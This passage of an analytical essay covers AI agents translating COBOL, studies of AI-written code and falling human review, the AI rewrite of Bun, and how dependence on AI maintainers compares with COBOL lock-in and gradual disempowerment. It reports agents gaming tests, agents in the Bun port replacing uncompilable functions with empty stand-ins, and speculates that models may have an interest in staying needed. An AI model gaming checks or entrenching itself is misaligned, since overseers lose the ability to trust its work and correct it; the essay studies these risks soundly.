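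GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol get the same COBOL score from Vals AI, but in OpenAI's test one fails nearly every task and the other fails almost none. OpenAI may have used harder programs. Its scoring is certainly stricter than an average of tests passed, under which the payroll program with the wrong deduction would score 83 per cent. On Vals AI's modern tools, GPT-6 Astra passed at least half of the hidden tests on 89 of 120 translations, but Vals AI credits only Claude Fable 5 with reproducing any tool exactly, which it did 6 times out of 120.

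As Exame points out, OpenAI wrote the test and ran it on its own models, and no outsider has validated the results. Even if the 97.9 per cent is right and carried over to real systems, it would leave many errors. Bank of New York Mellon had 112,500 COBOL programs in 2012. If 2.1 per cent of their translations had at least one fault, that would be about 2,400 programs, and the bank wouldn't know which. At the cheaper setting, the number would be about 15,000.

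### One cent on half the claims

A bank or agency that translates a program usually wants behavioural equivalence, meaning that the new program gives the same outputs as the old one for every input that matters. OpenAI's example of how this fails is the default described in the first section, where COBOL drops extra decimals unless the programmer writes ROUNDED. An agent translating the benefit calculation into Java might write the division like this:

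```
benefit = wages.divide(new BigDecimal("26"), 2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP);
```

BigDecimal is Java's type for exact decimal numbers. The line divides the wages by 26, keeps two decimals and rounds a half cent up, as most people would. The COBOL instead cuts off everything after the second decimal. To match it, the last argument would have to be RoundingMode.DOWN. The COBOL line doesn't specify this, so the agent has to know the default and remember to apply it.

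| Best quarter's wages | COBOL pays | Java, rounding | Java, cutting off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $384.61 | $384.62 | $384.61 |
| $10,400 | $400.00 | $400.00 | $400.00 |
| $11,000 | $423.07 | $423.08 | $423.07 |
| $12,000 | $444.00 | $444.00 | $444.00 |
| $30,000 | $153.84 | $444.00 | $444.00 |

Dividing a whole number of cents by 26 leaves a remainder between 0 and 25, and the two methods differ when it is 13 or more. The rounding version therefore overpays half of the claims below the cap by a cent. A state paying 500,000 such claims a week would overpay 250,000 of them, for a total of $2,500 a week or $130,000 a year. Most failures in this history cost more, but the payment file would no longer match the old system's totals, and the state's own rules may not allow the extra cent.

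Testing the Java program against the old program's results would easily catch this fault. Each claim below the cap has an even chance of revealing it, so comparing just ten of them would find it 99.9 per cent of the time. But if the agent writes its own tests and calculates the expected benefit by dividing $10,000 by 26 and rounding to the nearest cent, it will get $384.62. The Java program will produce the same figure, so every test will pass despite the fault.

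In the last row of the table, the COBOL program pays $153.84 because its field is too small for the true result, while both Java versions pay the correct $444. Strictly, the Java versions have failed to reproduce the original, and a benchmark that uses the old outputs as its answer key would mark them wrong. But an agency that copied the error would go on underpaying people by $290 a week. If it accepts the correction, it has to decide whether to repay those it underpaid before. Somebody in the agency therefore has to decide what counts as "every input that matters", and a test can only show them where a decision is needed.

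### How to test for equivalence

To test a translation, programmers usually start by collecting inputs, ideally real records from the live system. They also have to reproduce everything else the program reads, including the date, the rate tables and the order of the files, or the outputs may differ for reasons unrelated to the translation. They then compare the outputs of the original and translated programs character by character and trace the differences, much as a bank does when it replaces one function at a time.

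A program can pass a large test suite and still make many errors. If it gets a share f of all claims wrong, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen claims right is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 400 tests, about the size of Vals AI's largest suites for modern tools, a program with an error rate of 0.75 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. At that rate, it would get 3,750 of the 500,000 claims paid each week wrong.

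Rare rules are harder to test. If a rule applies to one claim in 10,000, a random sample of 400 claims has a 4 per cent chance of including such a claim. A full week of real claims would include about 50. Testers can do much better than random sampling by choosing inputs at the edges, such as wages just below and above $26,000, where the field overflows. An agent can help a lot by reading the program and listing every condition that changes the result. But if it missed a condition while translating, it may well miss it again while listing.

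Agents can also pass tests without doing the work. *FreshBrew* (2025), a benchmark for agents that upgrade old Java projects, reports that agents game the tests, and argues that without a formal specification the best check is a suite that exercises most of the code. Vals AI's checker is also meant to catch such gaming. In a COBOL migration, a new program could pass by storing the expected answers for last year's test claims, or despite dropping a rule that no test uses. The people running the migration should therefore hide some test records from the agent.

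### What real systems add

OpenAI's own post says that using translated code in production "still requires expert review and testing against the system's business rules and dependencies". For many old systems, nobody has written those rules down, so the program is the only specification. Testers can still compare the old and new programs' outputs, but they can't tell whether a behavior is an intended rule or a mistake, or whether a difference is harmless. Benchmarks avoid this problem because their creators have already decided what counts as correct.

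Test data is another difficulty, because the best inputs are real claims or transactions, which contain names, incomes and account numbers that an agency can't freely send to an AI company. The agency can run the agent inside its own network, or replace the personal details with invented ones. But if the invented values are tidier than the real ones, the test loses the records that cause trouble, such as a claim from 1987 with letters in the wage field. A developer who has access to the real data may have to run the comparison and describe the differences to the agent, which is slow.

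Benchmarks also leave out much of the mainframe. Tchourakov and colleagues compiled their COBOL tasks with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and only approximated the job scheduling language, transaction software and databases that many real programs need. IBM's compilers have rounded numbers differently from one another in rare cases, so matching output under GnuCOBOL doesn't prove that a program will behave the same way on a bank's mainframe. Most benchmark programs stand alone, whereas a real program may share its record layouts with hundreds of others, so an agent could translate one program perfectly and still break the nightly batch run.

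How well agents can migrate COBOL depends on the kind of program. Cognition (2026), which sells coding agents, says that batch jobs make up 30 to 50 per cent of COBOL migrations. These jobs suit agents because they turn an input file into an output file, so an agent can revise and rerun its version until the outputs match. Live transaction systems are harder to check this way because their results also depend on what other users are doing at the same moment and on decades of stored data. In April 2026 Cognition thought that migrating these systems without human help "remains out of reach", although agents could help developers trace the code. Better models have appeared since then, but they would still need a safe copy of the live system to practise on.

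In notes on COBOL migration with AI, Microsoft (2025) advised teams to map which programs call which, to generate tests or build on any surviving test files, and to remove routines that modern libraries already provide before translating the rest. The maps were mainly for human engineers. The models worked better from one step to the next when they had well-organised notes to read, especially notes that an AI model had written earlier.

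Detailed first-hand accounts of AI carrying out a whole migration mostly concern newer code. Anthropic has described how its staff used Claude to move an internal tool off Python. The main part of the job used 27 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Building the tool for every type of computer had taken 30 minutes per release, and compiling it now takes about two seconds. Another migration produced a single change of a million lines. Anthropic argues that a team no longer needs a crisis to justify a migration and that one chronic bottleneck is enough.

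That may well be true for Anthropic's kind of software. Its engineers know what their tools should do, can run old and new versions on their own computers, and can go back to the old version the same day if a new release has problems. A benefits agency or a bank with a 50-year-old core system has few of these advantages. In government, the nearest case is the IRS's Master File, where AI tools only sped up Java code that the agency had already converted. Social Security's plan for a rewrite within months would have been a much larger test.

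Cheap translation would at least change the order of work. An agency used to pay for years of analysis before it saw any new code. With an AI agent, it could have a rough Java version of one batch program within days, run it on last month's records inside its own network, and use any differences from the COBOL output to find the rules that nobody remembers.

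## What is known about code that AI agents write and maintain

Proving that only AI can maintain a system would require removing the agents and testing whether the remaining people could still change it safely and in time. Researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to count, such as how much code AI writes, how often a person reviews it and how often a team undoes a change. These measures can reveal trends in software, but not whether a particular system has already become one that only AI can maintain.

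### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that measuring by lines of code almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

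Anthropic produced these figures itself, and it sells the tool that wrote the code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* questioned an earlier claim of 90 per cent, which was based on remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Figures from outside the AI laboratories have been much lower. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive put AI's share of the company's code at about 30 per cent in April 2025. It also cited a study in *Science* which estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Both numbers are probably out of date.

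The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of whether people understand it. Suppose AI writes 80 per cent of the code in each of two teams. In one, engineers ask for one function at a time, then read and correct it. In the other, they describe a goal and merge whatever passes the tests. The first team could continue without AI, but more slowly, while the second might not understand its code well enough to maintain it.

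### Who still reads the code

A developer usually submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and approve before anyone merges it. Review catches mistakes and spreads knowledge of the system. If a team reviews every change, someone still knows roughly what the code does after its author leaves. Review is therefore a better guide than authorship to how much people know about the code, though still an indirect one.

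*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest study of one company. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

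AI may not have caused all of that rise. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared this with the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also paid for unlimited use, and the researchers treat their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

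By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, while the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on about 21 per cent, down from about 39 per cent. AI reviewed about 84 per cent, up from about 19 per cent.

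The table converts these percentages into rough numbers, for every 100 pull requests that the company had before the surge.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

At this company, the number of changes that no second person looked at grew about ninefold, even though people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before. Some of the changes without a second reader were surely trivial, and the developer who submitted each one may have read it carefully.

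Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covered 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 per cent of them. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a trace, so the share that nobody read is probably lower. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Ideally they would get more scrutiny, since core members are more likely to understand what a change might break.

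AI may not account for all of the drop in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked merged pull requests at 224 organisations and prominent developers in the AI field. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than the others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people produced it. Comments per thousand lines also fell for pull requests with no trace of AI. Reviewers may be busier, or those pull requests may contain AI-written code that the researchers could not detect.

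Human review fell most among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. In early 2024 about half of their pull requests had a human review. The share later dropped below 30 per cent, or to 40 per cent counting only projects that stayed active throughout. If more developers work this way, the overall average will probably move towards theirs.

### Has anything gone wrong yet?

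A study by He and colleagues found little damage from AI use. Developers' pull requests were no more likely to be reverted (undone after merging) once the developers had adopted AI. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. These results are evidence against the view that unreviewed AI code quickly breaks.

The revert rate can understate faults, however. At the usage level of April 2026, pull requests per developer had grown to 1.8 times their earlier number and reverts to 1.4 times, so the revert rate fell by about a fifth even though users of the software faced more reverted changes. Bug fixes had grown to 2.6 times their earlier number, and the researchers could not tell whether they repaired old faults or new ones. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, and a missing rounding rule that makes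 a benefit a cent too high may go unnoticed.

The company in the study had unlimited AI tools. Adopting them raised output by 44 per cent in repositories (project folders) created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the reason for the difference. The older code, which included a core that the company began writing in 2012, was still younger than almost any COBOL system in this history.

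The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, cited by He and colleagues, uses the terms "cognitive debt" and "intent debt" for what a team loses when it ships code its members haven't absorbed. Cognitive debt is roughly the gap between what the code does and what the team understands, and intent debt is the lack of a record of why the code is as it is. The terms are new, but Naur would have recognised this way of dividing knowledge about a system. The "debt" metaphor is a little misleading, because a borrower usually knows how much he owes, while a team may not know how much it doesn't understand. Commonwealth Bank, for example, found out how little it knew about its old applications only when it had to move them.

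The experimental evidence is mixed. He and colleagues review one study that linked AI assistance to developers having weaker understanding and less sense of ownership. They also review a controlled experiment, led by Markus Borg, in which developers extended code that others had written with AI help. It found no penalty for maintainability. This is evidence against the idea that AI produces code people can't read, but it is less informative about a team that has to find its way through millions of lines it has never opened, which was the difficulty with Bank of New York Mellon's COBOL.

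### Bun: a million new lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in a year, in a language called Zig. Zig programmers have to release memory by hand. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release it twice, the program may crash. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs. But Bun had grown to 535,496 lines, and Sumner thought rewriting it in Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

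*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents rewrote Bun in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5. He therefore had an incentive to present the project well, but he is unusually open about what went wrong.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust. Agents then analysed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set agents to work on all 1,448. One agent wrote each Rust file, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth corrected them. He ran about 50 such workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time. The first complete version failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors, which he gave to the agents as a list of tasks. At one point, instead of fixing functions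 that would not compile, the agents replaced them with empty stand-ins. When problems like this came up, Sumner changed the instructions and ran the workflow again instead of repairing the code himself. At public prices the work would have cost about $165,000.

Bun's tests made this possible because they were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, and could run against both the Zig version and the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite had 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted any. Most state agencies would have to write a similar set of tests before they could translate their benefit programs this way.

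#### What the tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and then broke, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently, like the COBOL division that drops the extra decimals. In one case, the Zig code checked a condition with an instruction that also added a file to a list. The agent translated it into a Rust instruction that runs in the developers' test builds but is left out of the version users get. In that version, the file was missing from the list, and a feature that refreshes web pages broke for some users.

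In another case, an agent set the size of a memory block to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment saying that the real value would come later. The original value was 2,048. With the smaller value, Bun could track about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects hit the limit. Programmers have made this kind of mistake since the 1960s, and the three-digit benefit field in the first section is a similar example. The agent's comment at least let whoever investigated see what had happened.

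A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks, passages where the programmer switches off some of Rust's protections. It estimated that the team could convert about 9,300 of them to ordinary safe code, and it listed functions that were wrongly labelled safe. AI also produced the audit, but anyone can repeat the count with a single published command. In the week of the merge, the developers patched 36 security problems that an attacker could have reached, according to the changelog *Bun's Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some of these may have been in the Zig version for years.

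#### Does anyone understand it?

The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a fast pace for careful review, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a working year. No one read all of it, but Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself next to the original. Liu (2026), a developer who writes about programming, objected that a codebase no one on the team has fully read "remains a black box to its maintainers", however thorough the tests.

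Sumner answers that the agents translated the program almost line by line, so anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. He prints the same function in both languages, and the two versions are very similar. I find his answer more convincing for this project than Liu's objection, because the people who had what Naur calls the theory of the program were still there and could carry it over. The answer would not help an organisation whose experts had left before the translation, because nobody there would understand the new version either.

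People and agents have maintained Bun together since then. Automated tools feed odd inputs to its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, around the clock. Claude proposes a fix for each fault they find, and a person reviews it. By July this had led to around 15 pull requests. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, and by early September version 1.4.1 had fixed another 202 issues.

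Prisma, a database company that hosts its customers' programs on Bun, compared the old version with the AI-assisted Rust rewrite. In one of its tests, the old version leaked memory, passing 900 megabytes at around the 96th repetition, until the system shut the program down. The Rust version peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions. Prisma also found the new code easier to contribute to, though it thinks people still need to rework parts of it "in pieces small enough for a human to reason about". However, according to a one-line listing on backlist, the maintainers of the video downloader yt-dlp have deprecated support for Bun, citing the AI-assisted rewrite and security risks in its supply chain.

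Bun is almost certainly not an AI-only system by the definition in the first section, because its creator still leads it and several of his colleagues worked on the Zig version. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that others could repeat the rewrite if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and money to spend on AI without knowing how well it will work. Many owners of COBOL systems have the money, but decades of retirements and thin documentation have left them without such engineers and tests.

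### When the model is withdrawn

Two events in 2026 came close to the test described at the start of this section. US export controls made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for about 18 days after its launch. Gergely mentions the gap only because Sumner did not want to say much about the port until it was over. In September OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models, and an agent that can't use tools can't edit files or run tests.

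It is unclear whether any software went without maintenance in the meantime. A project that delayed its fixes for two weeks would have had little reason to announce it, so the lack of a well-known case would prove little. Developers who had relied on the missing model could presumably have switched to an older one or a competitor's.

Short interruptions are also weak tests because a team discovers that it can't do without its agents only if it needs an urgent change while they are unavailable. Suppose that a project needs an urgent change twice a year on average, at random times. The chance of needing at least one in a given 18 days is about 9 per cent. Even if a thousand projects had depended completely on Fable and had no substitute, about nine hundred would have needed no urgent change in that time, and their teams wouldn't have discovered the problem. Similarly, unemployment offices went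 for years before 2020 without needing to change their systems urgently.

A company could measure its dependence on agents directly, which none of the studies of pull requests can do. For a week, it could switch off the agents that normally maintain a system and ask the staff to make a realistic change, much as a state could time its staff on an invented benefit. If the staff finish within the time that users could wait, the system is not AI-only. If they don't, the company has found out while the agents are still available to help it recover, for instance by explaining the code to the staff. The test would take a few engineers a week of work.

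### What a few years of data cannot show

The longest of these studies covers 28 months, and most of the agent-written code is less than two years old. Anyone who studied COBOL systems for 28 months in the mid-1970s would have found the original programmers still working on them, the faults repaired and the users reasonably content. The problems came later, as those programmers retired and nobody replaced their knowledge.

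In a simple model with invented numbers, each piece of reviewed code has one employee who remembers how it works, 15 per cent of the staff leave every year, and nobody passes on what they know. If people reviewed 89 per cent of the code when it was new, as they did at He and colleagues' company before the surge, the remaining staff would understand about 18 per cent of it after ten years. If people reviewed only 68 per cent, the remaining staff would understand about 13 per cent. After thirty years, they would understand less than 1 per cent in both cases. In this model, the fall in review that people now worry about matters much less than ordinary staff turnover.

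Real teams do better than the model predicts, because people relearn a program whenever they change it, as IRS staff do each year with the Individual Master File. If agents make the routine changes, staff lose that practice, even if someone carefully reviewed every new line when it was written. The loss would be hard to see in a study of pull requests, because work would still finish on time and the revert rate would stay flat.

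Agents might also make it much easier to relearn how a program works. A new employee could ask one what any part of the program does, though not always why it was written that way, whereas a new hire at a benefits office in 1995 had to find a colleague who remembered. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether people ask. Researchers could find out by timing how long the same teams take to make the same kind of change each year, starting while the people who directed the agents still work there.

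## How COBOL lock-in compares with dependence on AI maintainers

If agents make the routine changes and staff forget how a system works, its owner comes to depend on the agents. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that whole institutions could become dependent on AI, and that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. According to the paper, institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers, so neither can ignore them for long. As AI systems take over this work, an institution can keep running with fewer people, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. A ministry might end up with an AI-run bureaucracy whose decisions neither citizens nor the minister can follow. This can happen without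 any AI system planning it, as each office delegates its next task to save money.

### Writers who compare AI code with old code

The comparison with legacy software comes mostly from programmers who worry about "vibe coding", which means having an AI model write software from a description and not reading the result. In an essay reprinted in part in *Vibe code is legacy code* (2025), Steve Krouse writes, "We already have a phrase for code that nobody understands: legacy code." For people who don't understand their code, he adds in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), "your only recourse is to ask AI to fix it for you", which he compares to paying off one credit card with another.

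*Maintainability in the age of coding agents* warns that a neglected project becomes one no one can safely change, and gives "your bank's COBOL-based core systems" as an example. Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at Porto University, writes in CACM's *The Last Solo Programmers* that "skill sets often disappear faster than their relevance in deployed systems", and points to the COBOL still in production. He also recalls the comptometer, a mechanical calculator whose schools graduated more than 20,000 operators a year in the 1920s. Nobody needs that skill now because the machines are gone too, but COBOL programs stayed in use after many of the people who understood them had left.

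*Bun's migration from Zig to Rust as a potential case study* calls the AI rewrite of Bun "a good toy model of gradual disempowerment", because the developers once knew the code line by line and now supervise it through tests and audits that are partly AI work. Several commenters disagreed. One said programmers had long pasted together code they didn't understand from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. Another thought people had gained power, since they could now change software on a scale that was impossible before. A third replied that "all gradual disempowerment is local empowerment". Each developer who delegates a task can do more than before, and the disagreement is over what happens to developers as a group after everyone has done so for years.

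### From costly to leave to impossible to correct

An organisation can be locked in to a system and still control it. If a legislature raises the maximum benefit and the agency's programmers update the figure that night, the agency controls its COBOL system, even if replacing it would cost hundreds of millions. The agency has a more serious problem if it can't make the system do what the law requires.

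To correct a system, somebody has to notice that a result is wrong, know the right result, change the program, and confirm that the change worked. In a COBOL shop, the agency's own people do all of this. An AI agent usually takes over changing the program first. Then the agency asks it to write the tests, since it knows the code. After some years the staff who could work out a benefit by hand have moved on, and managers who want to know whether the payments are right ask the agent. Each step saves money and nobody decides to give up control, but by then the agency has no independent way to find out that the payments are wrong.

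*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes the same condition in finance, medicine and other essential services. An organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. On this account, the question is "whether delegation remains reversible in practice". The paper also lists ways to keep delegation reversible, including independent fallback systems and staff who retain their expertise.

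In a benefits office, the law can slow the slide into dependence on AI maintainers because people can check payments against it. A claimant with $30,000 in her best quarter who receives $153.84 a week can look up the formula and see that she should get $444. Many systems have no such outside standard. If an agency's program ranks claims by how suspicious they look, nobody can check the ranking against a statute. Even errors that people can see can go uncorrected. Michigan made more than 20,000 false fraud findings against people who knew the truth about their own earnings.

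One criticism of gradual accounts is that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) finds this assumption in the scenarios it examines, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. The history of COBOL suggests that dependence can grow even when the technology doesn't improve. From the 1980s onwards, agencies became more dependent on programs that stayed much the same, because the people who understood them left. Organisations could similarly become dependent on today's AI agents.

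### Seven points of comparison

| | COBOL systems | Systems that agents maintain | Easier to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where system knowledge sits | In long-serving staff, until they leave | In the code and the agents' notes | COBOL, while its experts stay |
| Can a person read the code? | Yes, slowly | Yes, so far | About equal |
| Speed of growth | Hundreds of lines a day in a large system | Up to tens of thousands | COBOL |
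| New maintainers | Months of training, then years of learning the system | Another model, within minutes | Agents |
| Suppliers | A few, which can raise prices or end support | Several, which can withdraw a model in a day | Disputed |
| Can all maintainers fail at once? | Unlikely, since people leave one by one | Yes, if many owners use one model | COBOL |
| Interest in staying needed | Sellers and contractors | Sellers, and possibly the models | COBOL |

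#### Knowledge of the system

Naur's account of how programs die assumes that somebody once understood them. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, argues that this may never have been true of generated code. An engineer who is new to a system and accepts a model's changes doesn't form a theory of how it works, and an engineer who already has a theory finds that it goes out of date. In Ginac's invented example, the designer of a payment service reviews and approves six months of generated changes, all of which pass their tests. Then customers start seeing duplicate charges. Relying on her knowledge of the old system, she goes straight to the check she wrote to prevent duplicates and finds it working. One of the changes had moved the step that gives each payment its identifying key, so every retry now arrives with a new key and her check treats it as a new payment.

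Ginac's framework is conceptual and rests on little data. If he is right, however, dependence on AI maintainers differs from COBOL lock-in in an important way. In 1995, a bank's veterans still had time to teach their successors. When veterans and newcomers both leave the thinking to the same AI tool, the veterans' knowledge goes stale while the newcomers fail to acquire any.

An experiment with novice programmers gives some support to the claim about newcomers. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices with unrestricted AI scored 92.4 per cent on making their programs work but only 23.1 per cent on repairing them on their own. Those who built their programs by hand scored 65.2 and 69.2 per cent on the same two measures. A third group used AI but had to pass an "explanation gate" before continuing, and scored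 89.1 and 61.5 per cent, so most of the loss in repair scores was avoidable. The repair scores are consistent with groups of only 13 or 26 people, and novices may not resemble bank staff.

So far, people make most of the later changes to agents' code in open-source projects, according to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. Earlier studies had disagreed about this, and one had found that the same agent made most of the follow-up fixes. Rahman and colleagues varied how they counted follow-up work and for how long, and people were in the majority every time. This is good evidence that AI-only maintenance wasn't the norm in these projects, but weaker evidence about companies whose managers push engineers to use agents for everything.

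#### Reading the code

A person with enough time can read both COBOL and AI-maintained code. COBOL became hard to follow mainly through decades of changes. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) attributes today's large, opaque codebases to a progressive drift between programs and their specifications. Because companies keep their COBOL private, the study had AI agents write programs and then degrade them to get realistic COBOL for testing tools.

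Agents mostly write in languages that millions of people know, but that may change. According to *does code quality still matter* (2026), nearly all programming languages exist to make programming easier for people, so if people stopped reading code, new languages could emerge that suit models better. An organisation that adopted one would no longer have its code in a language designed for people, as every COBOL owner still does. This hasn't happened yet, and a buyer could prohibit such languages in the contract.

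#### Speed

Wisconsin's benefit system grew to about 8.6 million lines in 50 years, or roughly 690 lines per working day. Programmers also deleted and rewrote code, so they handled more than that, but a small team could read it all. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* expresses doubt that anybody will "meaningfully maintain" 30,000 lines a day of dense AI code. One day's output would take a person 60 hours to read at 500 lines an hour. A project growing by 30,000 lines a day would reach the size of Wisconsin's system in 287 days.

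Fast code growth also makes agents harder to give up. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, Shore assumes that each month's worth of new code needs ten days of upkeep in its first year and five days in every later year. A team that writes 12 months' worth in a year must spend 60 days a year maintaining it after the first year. If agents double the team's output, that becomes 120 days. A team that later drops the agents because they cost too much loses the speed but still has 120 days of upkeep a year. Shore invented these figures as an illustration, but the same problem arises whenever upkeep grows with the amount of code. An agent that halved the upkeep of each line would remove the problem, though Shore has seen no good evidence that today's agents do.

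#### Finding a new maintainer

Agents have a clear advantage over COBOL programmers in being easier to replace. A state that lost its COBOL team had to wait while new people learned the system. A company can switch to another model in minutes, and the new model can read the whole codebase that day. Models can also read old systems. LeadDev reports that Thoughtworks, a consultancy that sells modernisation work, now regards generative AI as a "practical default" for understanding legacy code, including COBOL.

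The new model lacks the history that nobody wrote down. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives the example of someone who spends a week guiding an agent until a feature behaves exactly as it should. If another agent rewrites the feature six months later, the results of that week are lost.

#### Suppliers and shared failures

Writers disagree about how strongly companies are tied to their AI suppliers. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) considers the tie weaker than that to a software vendor, because several firms offer comparable models and the company keeps its code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that a company also adapts its tests, tools and staff skills to one supplier's agents, and calls this "software production lock-in". Rahman and colleagues found that when an agent changed agent-written code, it was almost always the same agent that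 had written the code. This may reflect lock-in, but many teams probably just subscribe to one product.

An AI supplier can act much faster than a mainframe supplier. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) accepts much of the hopeful view that AI lets people who can't program use their right to "fork" software (to copy it and develop it independently), but notes that the vendor of a remote model can change the model, withdraw it or refuse certain work. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers avoids most of this risk. Software also keeps running after the vendor withdraws the model, so a benefits system would keep paying under the existing formula until the law changed.

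COBOL programmers retire on different dates, and one bank's retirements don't affect another's, but thousands of organisations may use the same AI model, and an outage or a government order would reach all of them on the same day. During the two interruptions of 2026, customers could still rent other models, so a total failure is still hypothetical. Shared mistakes are the likelier problem. Two models might both round to the nearest cent where the old program drops the fraction. Suppose a model misreads 5 per cent of rules and a second model checks its work. If the checker's mistakes are independent, both get a rule wrong 0.25 per cent of the time. If the checker was trained on similar code and repeats half of the first model's mistakes, the figure is 2.5 per cent.

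### Is COBOL a weak precedent?

The best reason to doubt the comparison is that rewriting software has become much easier. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports from a meeting of software developers that one group had built a working copy of a COBOL compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. His colleagues used to advise against moving an old system unchanged to a new platform, because many of its features were no longer useful. An attendee who specialises in such work now thinks that an unchanged move should always be the first step, because the cost is no longer formidable. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so nobody can check these accounts.

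Agents may not need the old code. *Import AI 453* (Clark, 2026) describes MirrorCode, a test by the research organisations METR and Epoch in which an agent can run a program but not see its source, and must write a new one that behaves identically. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, which the testers guessed would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. If this works on larger systems, an organisation could replace a program that nobody can read by copying its behaviour. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) treats the specification as the thing to keep. From a 926-word specification, an agent wrote a new coding agent, which then built a correct version of itself from the same specification. On this view, people need to understand the specification and can regenerate the code from it at any time.

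In *Drying the Moat*, Kowal predicts that AI will end business models built on high switching costs, with COBOL "only the beginning". If he is right, today's owners of AI-written code could move off it far more easily than a bank could move off its mainframe in 1995.

These demonstrations are limited because anyone can compare the output of a compiler or a biology toolkit with the original's. A benefits system is harder to check because its results depend on wage files, dates and old exceptions, and its owner may want it to behave differently from the original. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* adds that users come to rely on behaviour nobody promised, such as the order of items in a file. Years of use have tested the old code in ways nobody wrote down, and its replacement has not had that testing. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from studies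 of legacy migration, in which testing and expert review remained decisive after AI had done the translation.

Owners of COBOL systems could also turn to people who had retired. The code stayed readable, and when New Jersey appealed for help, retired programmers offered it within days. A company whose agents wrote all its code has no former programmers to ask. It could go back to an earlier model if the supplier still offers it, but that model would have only the files to work from. Leaving an AI-maintained system may cost less than leaving COBOL, but its owner could have less help in an emergency.

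### Is it a strong one?

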